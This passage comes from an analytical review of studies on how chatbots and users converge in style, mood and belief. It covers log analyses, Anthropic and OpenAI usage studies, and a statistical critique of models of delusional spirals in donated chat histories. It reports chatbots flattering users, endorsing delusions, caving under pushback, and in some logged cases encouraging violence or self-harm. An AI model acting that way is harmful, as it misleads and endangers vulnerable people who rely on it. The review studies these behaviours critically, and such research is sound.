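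In a second 2025 paper, *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, the same team found a similar split when comparing answers to questions. Models' answers were closer to the question in meaning than people's were, but further from it in style. This also weakens the idea that chatbots mirror their users more than people do in every respect. Chatbots repeat the question's topic, which may largely explain Blevins's high scores for nouns.

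*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, presented at a conference in August 2026, also reports different results for meaning and style. In 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong, users and the AI converged in meaning in about 77 percent of conversations and diverged in linguistic style in about 57 percent, and the AI adapted more than the users did.

These percentages count conversations and do not measure how far each one moved. If similarity rose or fell by chance, about half of the conversations would diverge, so 57 percent diverging in style is only a modest tendency. The 77 percent for meaning is more striking, but the study also found that convergence depended on how tightly a conversation kept to its topic. When a user starts with a vague question about holidays and ends up discussing one hotel, the user's messages and the chatbot's will become more similar in meaning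 even if neither changes their opinion.

### Differences between countries

In *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, Chang and Wang (2025) used PRISM to test whether adaptation depends on a user's culture. They grouped participants by six characteristics of their country of birth, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They then measured style matching in 112 categories of words, including function words and words for emotions and time.

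Chang and Wang report that styles converge as conversations get longer, but their test does not show this. They counted a category as converging if its matching grew faster than the average across all categories, and as diverging if it grew more slowly. Of the 98 categories that differed significantly from the average, 58 were above it. Some categories would be above average even if users and chatbots were becoming less alike overall.

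Their results on direction are more useful. They used Granger causality to test whether each side's earlier words helped predict the other's later ones. Depending on the cultural group, the user's words helped predict the chatbot's in 47 to 81 percent of categories, and the chatbot's helped predict the user's in 18 to 46 percent. Chance would produce about 5 percent. This suggests influence in both directions, more often from the user to the chatbot, which agrees with Blevins and with Chen and colleagues. However, a shared topic could produce some of these results, and the conversations averaged only 3.4 exchanges, which leaves very little earlier text to predict from.

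The cultural differences are less convincing. In countries that score high on "indulgence" (social freedom to enjoy life), the chatbot appeared to adapt in 81 percent of categories and users in 46 percent. In countries that score low, the figures were 52 and 19 percent. On five of the six characteristics, users adapted more in the group where the chatbot also adapted more. Chang and Wang interpret this in several cases as reciprocity. But the same pattern would appear if some groups had simply contributed more conversations, because larger samples make it easier to reach statistical significance for both the chatbot and users.

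Culture also made little difference to the amount of style matching. Of the 112 categories, it had a significant effect only on words of necessity, such as "need" and "must". Users and chatbots matched each other's use of these words more when the user came from a country that accepts hierarchy.

### Beyond the tenth exchange

Almost all of this evidence covers the first ten exchanges or so. Blevins excluded longer conversations. Chen and colleagues analysed only ten turns of each conversation, although the conversations averaged about 18 exchanges. Hardly any of Durandard and colleagues' WildChat conversations reached twenty exchanges.

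A straight line fitted to ten turns can't show whether users' extra similarity keeps growing or levels off. If it kept growing by 0.004 per turn, it would rise by 0.4 over a hundred turns, about ten times its average level in the study. If it levelled off after the tenth turn, it would barely rise any further.

Two details in Chen and colleagues' results suggest settling rather than a runaway. The users' drift was weaker when the first comparison was left out, so it may already have been slowing down. And GPT-4o did not become any more similar to its users after its first reply, though in a runaway it should have. But these results are about function words, such as "the" and "you", and a user and a chatbot could talk each other into an extreme belief without changing how often either uses them.

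The logs contain little evidence about what users carry over into their next conversation. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users, identified by IP address, through 139,535 conversations. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording used to request it, such as "can you please" or "I want you to". Users settled on their wording within a few conversations, and phrases they used early on were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur.

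If people were steadily adopting the chatbot's style, their requests should have kept changing. But the study covers only opening messages and does not compare them with the chatbot's language. Users might adapt during each conversation and return to their old style at the start of the next, much as people drop a conceptual pact when they change partners.

Zhu and colleagues treat users' switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a natural experiment, and find that users began to vary their wording again when they switched. This is some evidence that the choice of chatbot affects how people write, but users chose when to switch, and they may have been responding to GPT-4's reputation rather than its replies.

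Hicke and Tomlinson found similarly stable habits among 11,905 Copilot users, whom they could identify much more reliably. A person's sentences grew only 6 to 10 percent longer over the time they used Copilot. Across all users, the increase over the same months was about three times as large, because newcomers wrote differently from people who had joined earlier. Researchers who compared users' language in April and September without following individuals could easily mistake the arrival of newcomers for convergence on the chatbot.

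The donated ChatGPT histories show users following the chatbot in another way. Karnam and colleagues recorded whether the chatbot suggested where the conversation should go next and whether the user accepted. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6 percent, so they accepted about 43 percent of the suggestions they received. The share of conversations in which they accepted at least one rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, increasing markedly after GPT-4o was released. Longer conversations and more frequent suggestions may explain some of that rise. But a user who accepts a series of suggestions can end up far from the original question, and a comparison of function words would not detect that drift.

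## Logs of personal and companion use

People who treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or counsellor say more about their feelings than most users in the public logs, so their conversations are a better place to look for shared moods and beliefs. These conversations are private, so outside researchers mainly have excerpts that users chose to publish or donate. The companies publish only statistics.

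### Screenshots from companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots with a persona that the user can befriend or date. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied 39,554 screenshots of chats that users of such apps posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An image-reading model transcribed the screenshots and recorded who wrote each message. Three people checked 200 screenshots and found the transcription about 90 percent accurate. A classifier trained on Reddit comments then scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, including joy, love, sadness and anger.

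The strongest emotion in the chatbot's reply matched the strongest emotion in the user's message far more often than chance would predict. The two sides' emotions also followed more similar courses than those of randomly paired users and chatbots. The average cosine similarity between the two sides' emotion scores was 0.46, but this result means little because the researchers compared it with zero. The scores can't be negative, so the cosine can't be either, and even unrelated messages would average above zero.

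Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots amplify users' emotions as well as mirroring them, but their figures don't support this. They predicted each reply's emotion score from the score of the user's message before it, so amplification would give a slope above 1. They report slopes from 0.089 to 0.333, though their table also gives 0.068 for surprise. The slope for anger was 0.113, so when a user's anger score rose by 0.6, the reply's rose by only about 0.07. For joy, which had the steepest slope, the same increase in the user's score predicted a rise of 0.20 in the reply's. Noisy scores do flatten a slope, but to reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.113, noise would have to make up nearly nine-tenths of the variation in users' scores.

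The claim of amplification is based on a separate test. The researchers took the first user message in each chat that scored above 0.5 for an emotion, and found that the reply scored higher for that emotion than the chatbots' overall average. If chatbots average 0.05 for anger, a reply scoring 0.12 to a message scoring 0.70 would pass this test, even though it is much less angry than the user's message. On average, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users, and more joy, optimism and sadness.

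Runaway convergence is still possible with slopes below 1. In the linear loop, the slopes are rough estimates of c, the user's influence on the chatbot. If each side's mood mostly carried over from one message to the next (a = d = 0.8), joy would run away once b, the chatbot's influence on the user, exceeded 0.12. For anger, the threshold would be about 0.35. The screenshots average 5.5 turns, about three of them the chatbot's, which is too few to estimate a, b and d well.

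They also can't show who set the tone. Users were the first to exceed 0.5 for seven of the eight emotions, but a screenshot can begin mid-conversation and leave out the messages that set the mood. Chu and colleagues say that users overwhelmingly initiate harmful content. Their counts of first high harassment scores support this only in the first visible turn, where users had 827 and chatbots had 679. Over the first four turns, users had 1,947 and chatbots had 2,339.

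A user and a chatbot can also match each other's tone in a quarrel. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears at a chatbot, which screams back in rage.

Users chose these excerpts for posting, often because they were sensational or funny. A reply that matches the user's outburst makes a better post than one that calmly changes the subject, which would make mirroring look stronger than it usually is. Absurdly inappropriate replies are also funny, and posting those would make mirroring look weaker.

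*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) suggests that companion apps do more than mirror their users. In the study, simulated users talked to Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode. The users' messages most often showed neutrality, approval, desire or confusion, while Replika's replies most often showed curiosity. A companion can keep a user talking by asking questions, without copying the user's mood.

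### Tone over a conversation and over weeks

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) sampled about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from April 2025. It classed 2.9 percent as affective, meaning that the user wanted something like counselling, company or relationship advice. In those with at least six user messages, a model rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a scale from −1 to +1. Outside role-play, users' tone became slightly more positive on average. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude doesn't generally reinforce negative emotions.

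This result is weak evidence about entrainment because the study did not measure Claude's tone. Anthropic also acknowledges that users may have started by describing a problem, which could equally explain the rise in Heffner and colleagues' experiment.

A user's tone can improve while their beliefs worsen. In the instructions for rating tone, included in the study's appendix, Anthropic tells the model to ignore the subject entirely and gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. This measure would therefore rate a conversation positively if the user became joyfully convinced of being a prophet. The study deliberately left out delusions and extreme use.

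The appendix also reports that the distribution of changes in tone had a single peak near zero, so the average doesn't combine one large group of users who cheered up with another who spiralled downward. But the distribution wouldn't look any different if one conversation in a thousand spiralled.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than 3 million conversations. It followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud, for up to three months. Automatic classifiers flagged emotional cues from the user, such as affection or a request for support, and from the chatbot, such as pet names. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations.

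For each user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the share of each day's conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but some rose. This is reassuring about the typical heavy user, but people entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. If that day was also unusually emotional for them, their later days would tend to look calmer whatever ChatGPT did.

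With only a few weeks of data per person, some users' lines would rise by chance even if nobody had changed. Shuffling the order of each user's days would show how many to expect. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the chatbot or events in the user's life caused a rise. The classifiers judged each conversation as a whole, so the results don't show whether the user or the chatbot became affectionate first.

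The same team's 28-day trial, which 981 people completed, gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voice versions of ChatGPT, one engaging and the other emotionally distant. The engaging voice expressed more emotional cues than the distant one, but its users did not clearly express more than the distant voice's users. This suggests that b was small for these people, as in the experiment where users of a friendly guide did not adopt its style. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialized less at the end, but they had chosen how long to use it, so longer use may not have been the cause. The trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also warns that the effects are hard to interpret because the user's and the chatbot's behavior affect each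 other.

A chatbot's replies can also change over weeks without the user obviously changing. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 386 conversations from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to GPT-4.1 with a memory of earlier sessions. A language model sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress or a statement of belief, and replies into seven, such as advice or follow-up questions. When users expressed distress about their own feelings, the probability that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere instead, but rarely challenged what they said. The mix of users' message types did not detectably change.

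This is not convergence, and it may have a harmless explanation, since a chatbot that remembers three earlier conversations has less to ask. The categories also don't record how severe the distress was, so users' distress might have eased or worsened without changing category. But the result shows why a single estimate of c may not hold for a whole relationship. A chatbot with stored memory may respond differently to the same kind of message in the fourth week.

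The researchers also examined 145 companion-app transcripts donated by users. Replika mostly answered distress with follow-up questions, which fits the curiosity it showed in the test with simulated users. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the transcripts came from 112 different characters.

### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

The largest study of harmful influence in personal conversations also comes mainly from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. They rated three kinds of it from none to severe:

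| Kind of potential | What it means | A severe case | Usual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could distort the user's beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | Escalating |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Stable |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Stable, but many escalate |

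Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, occurring in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer but occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 percent of those about software.

These figures measure the risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and involving actions in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended.

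The escalating conversations are the closest thing in these logs to runaway convergence. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude did, and the user then elaborated on it. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, some users went from a suspicion to a story of organized surveillance, while Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The most common subject was what other people were thinking, as with the woman whose colleague ignored her report. Claude made things up outright less often than it agreed in a flattering way.

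Two features of the method weaken the finding that most of these conversations escalate. First, Claude judged groups of conversations rather than individual ones. It summarized each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and Claude then described each group and judged from the description whether its conversations escalated. If 30 of a group's 55 conversations escalated and Claude labeled the group as escalating, all 55 count. Second, the analysis includes only conversations that reached at least a moderate level. Few people open with a fully developed conspiracy theory, so most of these conversations had to escalate to reach that level. The analysis leaves out conversations in which a user voiced a suspicion and Claude talked them out of it.

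Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received more approval than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of harm to judgements or actions received much less. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery makes people more willing to return. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker one.

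Training on such ratings could reinforce the behavior, so the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models alone are unlikely to explain it. Changes in who leaves ratings and why could explain part of it. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes, better models that eliminate those mistakes would raise the disempowering share from 5 to 8.3 percent with no additional cases. The share also rose within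 the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't fully explain the rise.

A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy directly. Users asked for personal guidance in about 6 percent of its million conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. These figures don't continue the earlier study's trend, because that study measured disempowerment potential, not sycophancy.

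Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the others. This is consistent with Claude moving toward users under pressure. The evidence would be stronger if the figures showed that the sycophancy came after the pushback, because users may also push back more on subjects where Claude is sycophantic anyway.

Anthropic then tested whether newer models could break the pattern. It gave them parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and had them continue as if they had written those replies. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In the linear loop, this test reflects d, the chatbot's influence on itself, as well as c. A model that can stop flattering the user after it has started is less likely to sustain a spiral. The models differed in many ways, so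 Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the training examples it had written for this purpose.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's studies use Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only counts and summaries of groups of conversations. Quotations in the summaries are illustrative, not exact. OpenAI's classifiers similarly turned each conversation into a set of labels. These methods let the companies study millions of intimate conversations without employees reading them.

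Both companies have published many of their prompts, so outsiders can check the definitions by running the prompts on public conversations and seeing whether they agree with the labels. Anthropic tried out its definitions of affective use on WildChat. But outsiders can't check the labels on the conversations used for the published figures.

Classifier errors matter most for rare events. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe reality distortion, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076 percent. Sharma and colleagues say that over 95 percent of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. But a "severe" rating counts as agreement under that standard even when the human chose "moderate", so the figure doesn't show how many severe cases were real. The initial screening also made the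 opposite error, missing about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

Rates per conversation also don't show how cases are distributed among people. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random across conversations, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one case. Alternatively, a small number of users could account for nearly all cases, and most people would never encounter one. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users across conversations, so their data can't show which is true.

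Augustin and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be more than half a million people. Anthropic's figure of 0.076 percent is similar only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted people with possible symptoms and Anthropic counted conversations in which a chatbot might mislead someone. Neither figure shows whether the chatbot made anyone's mental health worse.

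For studying entrainment, the most important information lost is the order of the messages. A label such as "escalating" or "affectionate" for a whole conversation doesn't show which side changed first, or whether the other followed. The companies could preserve privacy by scoring each message separately, estimating how much each user and the chatbot influence each other, and publishing only the distribution of those estimates, including the extremes. Until they do, outside researchers who want to follow long personal conversations message by message depend on people who donate their chats, including some who did so after being harmed.

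## Logs donated by people who were harmed

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. It began as a handful of people chatting on Reddit, including Allan Brooks, and had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some members have given researchers their chat histories. Many contain thousands of messages, so they cover the long stretches of conversation that studies of everyday use leave out. Outsiders can also follow them message by message.

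### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat histories of 19 people, found through the group, a survey and journalists. The histories contain 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. One person's history makes up 31 percent of the messages, and three people's make up 57 percent. Where the files identify the chatbot's model, it was GPT-4o for 81 percent of messages and GPT-5 for 12 percent.

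The cases differ in who supplied the strange idea. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts as evidence against its sentience, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence. A third asked for a ritual message to preserve the chatbot's personality, which could be lost between conversations, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it as they went.

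One participant, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

The histories omit some of what users saw. When a user regenerates a reply or edits a message, ChatGPT stores the alternatives as branches of a tree, and the researchers kept only one branch. If a user regenerated a reply until they liked it, the log may contain only the version they chose, and some of the chatbot's apparent agreement would then reflect the user's choice.

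The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a romantic declaration or a claim that the chatbot is sentient. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored how well each message matched each code from 0 to 10, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the rest.

To check these labels, three people judged each of 560 messages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566 between Gemini and the majority of the raters. The raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.613 on a related measure. Gemini's errors were mostly finding the code where the raters did not. Among the 280 messages chosen at random, Gemini found the code in 49, while the majority of the raters found it in 25. The rates below may therefore be too high, in some cases by a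 factor of two or more.

### What each side wrote

Several codes have a version for each side, so their rates can be compared directly. These are averages of the 19 people's individual rates:

| Content | Chatbot's messages | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Mystical or pseudoscientific themes | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| Implies that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
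| Expresses friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |

The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. This doesn't show that the chatbots led the users into them, since a chatbot's message is usually much longer and so more likely to contain a delusional sentence.

When every message counts equally, about 22 percent of the chatbots' messages expressed romantic interest. This is more than twice the percentage found by averaging over people, because a few people with very long chat histories had most of the romantic conversations.

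Moore and colleagues also report that more than 45 percent of all messages showed signs of delusion. This category is much broader than endorsing a delusion. For example, it includes any message in which the user asks the chatbot why it feels angry.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's introduction, but in more than 70 percent according to the chart that reports the rate and the project's web page. The lower figure is safer to use. Most of that figure comes from praise, encouragement and reassurance, which appeared in 65 percent of messages and included remarks as mild as "You're on the right track". In 37.5 percent of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, though this was one of the least reliable codes. The raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages that Gemini had marked with it.

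How often a chatbot praises users is a poor guide to whether it will support a delusion. Moore and colleagues had newer models answer messages from 18 of these histories in their replay test, *DelusionEval*. GPT-5.4 was less warm than GPT-4o overall, but it still praised or encouraged the user in 61.7 percent of its replies to one set of messages, compared with 88.6 percent for GPT-4o. On another set, it endorsed a delusion in 1.2 percent of replies, compared with 36.7 percent for GPT-4o.

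The most alarming results concern violence and self-harm. The researchers checked every such message from the users by hand and confirmed 69 that expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 that expressed violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, which looks like the rate of discouragement in the wrong place.)

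These rates are uncertain because nobody checked all of the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, the raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that Gemini had marked as facilitating violence. The violent messages were also concentrated in a few histories, and only two people wrote five or more.

### Romance, sentience and long conversations

After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. The chatbot may have been following the user, but these ratios aren't enough to establish that, because "usual" means the average over everyone's messages, including those of people who used the chatbot to develop theories of physics and had no romance with it. When someone is having a romance with the chatbot, both sides will express romantic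 interest more often than average, whether or not either is responding to the other's last message.

Romantic messages also went with long conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how many messages are left in a conversation:

log(messages left) = β0 + β1 × code present + β2 × position + error

Position is the fraction of the conversation that has already passed. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the expected number of messages left was more than twice as high. It was also higher when the chatbot claimed to be sentient, apparently by at least 50 percent, though the paper's wording is ambiguous.

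It is tempting to conclude that romance keeps people talking. However, the number of messages left equals the total length times (1 − position), so

log(messages left) = log(total length) + log(1 − position)

At any given position, the regression only compares the total lengths of conversations. Halfway through, a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left and a 20-message conversation has 10. A positive β1 means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. It would still be positive if romance appeared only after hundreds of messages, or if people who fall in love with chatbots also write more about everything else.

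The paper says that romance and claims of sentience could either promote long conversations or result from them, although the title of Stanford University's news story about the study, *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, implies that the relationship comes first. Experimental evidence supports the possibility that they result from long conversations. In *DelusionEval*, adding 100 earlier messages to the context raised relationship-building behavior, such as expressions of romance or friendship, by about 6 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown it.

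To test the first possibility, researchers could check whether users at the same message number, say the 50th, are more likely to continue if they have just received a romantic reply. Researchers would have to compare each user's conversations with that same user's other conversations.

### Four paths of influence

In the same 19 histories, Mehta and colleagues tried to find out which side was moving the other. Their latent-influence model uses only one label per message, which records whether the message endorses a delusion. It has four paths of influence, which correspond to the four weights in the linear loop:

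- From the chatbot to the user (b), which they call belief reinforcement.
- From the user to the chatbot (c), or belief mirroring.
- From the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones (a), or belief entrenchment.
- From the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones (d), or self-consistency maintenance.

Each path has a running total, called a latent state because it is calculated rather than observed. Every delusional message adds 1 to the total on the paths that lead from its author. The total then shrinks by a constant proportion with each turn of the speaker being influenced:

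new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + new delusional messages)

Here λ is the path's decay rate. All the totals start again from zero when a new conversation begins. To predict a message, the researchers multiply the total on each path by that path's strength, β, and add the results to a baseline:

log-odds of a delusional user message = user's baseline + β × total from chatbot + β × total from user

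A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. The strengths and baselines can differ from person to person. On average, the baselines correspond to a 5 percent chance that a user's message is delusional and a 7 percent chance that a chatbot's is.

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user, so that the chatbot could echo the user but not affect them. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model predicts the labels better, was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for this one-way version. Twice the difference is about 2,988. With the full model's three extra parameters (the path's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate), chance would produce a value above 16.3 only once in a thousand tests.

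So the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, which is a form of Granger causality. But the test result is enormous mostly because there are so many messages. Averaged over the 180,921 user messages, the full model gave the label that actually occurred a probability less than 1 percent higher than the one-way model did.

### How long an influence lasts

The next table lists the estimates. The last three columns are in log-odds. The researchers report the averages, and the two columns before them are calculated from β and λ.

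| Path | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Effect on the very next message | Total effect on all later messages | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 4.03 | 1.09 |

Users appear to have a far stronger influence on the chatbot than the reverse, 5.68 against 1.25, but it fades faster. After t turns, the two influences of a single message are 5.68 × e^(−1.51t) and 1.25 × e^(−0.86t). They are equal when

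t = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) = 1.514/0.65 ≈ 2.3 turns

From then on, the chatbot influences the user more than the user influences the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues therefore conclude that people affect chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots affect people for longer.

The numbers exaggerate the contrast. No message receives the full 5.68, because the model applies one turn of decay before the next message. The effect on the chatbot's next reply is 1.25, which raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7 to 21 percent. A delusional reply has an effect of 0.53 on the user's next message, which raises the chance that the message is delusional from 5 to 8 percent.

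By the second turn, the user's influence on the chatbot is 0.28 and the chatbot's influence on the user is 0.22. By the third, the chatbot's influence is larger, at 0.09 compared with 0.06, but influences this small raise the odds by only 10 and 6 percent. The chatbot's influence lasts longer, but a delusional message from the user still has the larger total effect over all later turns.

### Why the chatbot's own messages matter most

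The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average. This average depends on how strongly one delusional message affects everything after it and how often such messages occur, so multiplying the two gives a rough check. One delusional message from the chatbot had an effect of 4.03 on its later messages, and 28.6 percent of its messages endorsed a delusion, so its average self-influence should be about 4.03 × 0.286 = 1.15, close to the reported 1.09. The user endorsed a delusion in 15.3 percent of messages, and the same calculation gives 3.00 × 0.153 = 0.46, compared with a reported 0.39.

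The chatbot's self-influence is therefore larger than the user's mainly because the chatbot produced delusional messages almost twice as often, while the total effect per delusional message differs by only about a third. This higher frequency also explains why the chatbot influenced users more on average than they influenced it (0.38 against 0.24), although each of its delusional messages had a smaller total effect.

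Both kinds of self-influence fade slowly, with a half-life of about two and a half turns, so the effects of successive messages accumulate. If the user never endorses the delusion, the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional is 17 percent after one delusional reply and 60 percent after five in a row. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended. This fits how a chatbot works, since it produces each reply from text that includes its earlier replies.

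The estimates also allow a rough calculation of whether the loop sustains itself. If either side endorses delusions in a constant share of its messages, its influence along each path settles at that share of the path's total effect in the table. With the average strengths, the two rates can hold steady only at about 6 percent for the user and 12 percent for the chatbot, so a delusional stretch would eventually die down toward those rates.

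Now suppose that the chatbot's self-influence is one standard deviation above the average, at 1.65 instead of 1.25. A second resting point appears, where the chatbot endorses delusions in about 93 percent of its replies and the user in about 16 percent of messages. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user hardly changes the chatbot's rate at this point. What keeps such a conversation delusional is mostly the chatbot's consistency with itself, and much less an exchange in which each side pushes the other further. (The calculation replaces individual messages with average rates, so it ignores chance runs of delusional messages, which could keep either kind of conversation going for longer.)

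If the chatbot's self-influence is the main problem, developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a delusional reply, as Mehta and colleagues recommend. *DelusionEval* comes close to such a test by having the newer models continue from the original chatbot's delusional replies. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed the delusion, while Grok 4.20 did so in 62.3 percent of its replies. The estimate of 1.25 therefore mostly describes GPT-4o and shouldn't be applied to other models.

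### What else could produce these estimates

The model uses one baseline for all of a person's conversations, but the same person might ask about taxes in one conversation and telepathy in another. Both sides' delusional messages will then cluster in the telepathy conversation, so the shared topic can look like influence even if neither side affects the other.

Controlling for the user's own earlier messages would remove only part of this false effect, because the chatbot's messages carry further information about which conversation they come from. Estimates of self-influence would also be too high, since a topic lasts for many turns. Giving each conversation its own baseline would be a useful check, at least for the longer ones.

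The labels cause a similar problem, because Gemini labeled each message with the three preceding messages as context. A user's "I knew it" may count as delusional only because of what the chatbot said just before, in which case the labeling itself creates a link between the two sides. The human raters saw the same three messages, so their agreement with Gemini can't be used to measure how strong that link is.

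The evidence that these labels are accurate is also thin. Mehta and colleagues report that Gemini was right about 75 percent of the chatbot messages and 67 percent of the user messages it marked as delusional. These figures match Moore and colleagues' validation sample, which had only 20 messages for each code, so they apparently come from 9 of 12 and 8 of 12 messages. The latent-influence model treats every label as certain, so labeling errors can also look like influence.

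All 19 people took part because they had been harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out histories that showed no evidence of delusions. If a chatbot endorsed a thousand people's odd ideas and most of them were unaffected, only the others would appear in a sample like this. The estimate of b therefore describes people who turned out to be susceptible. The influence seems to have been widespread among them. The average b was 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people, which implies a positive value for almost everyone, although 19 people are too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

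Neither study has a comparison group, so it is unclear which of these patterns are specific to delusional spirals. A chatbot that helps someone write a fantasy novel for six months may also praise them in most of its messages and stay consistent with itself. The 300 ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected from regular users would be a natural comparison, if those users agreed.

Mehta and colleagues consider an experiment unethical because it would mean trying to produce delusions in people. An experiment that only made the chatbot more sceptical would be easier to defend, but its effects would be hard to predict from the logs. The model includes the chatbot's endorsements of delusions but has no separate term for its refusals and corrections.

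### Interviews with nine users

A transcript contains what a person typed, which may differ from what they believed. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many started with practical tasks, then drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. One described the chatbot as "a resource tool" that "eventually turned into some emotional venting".

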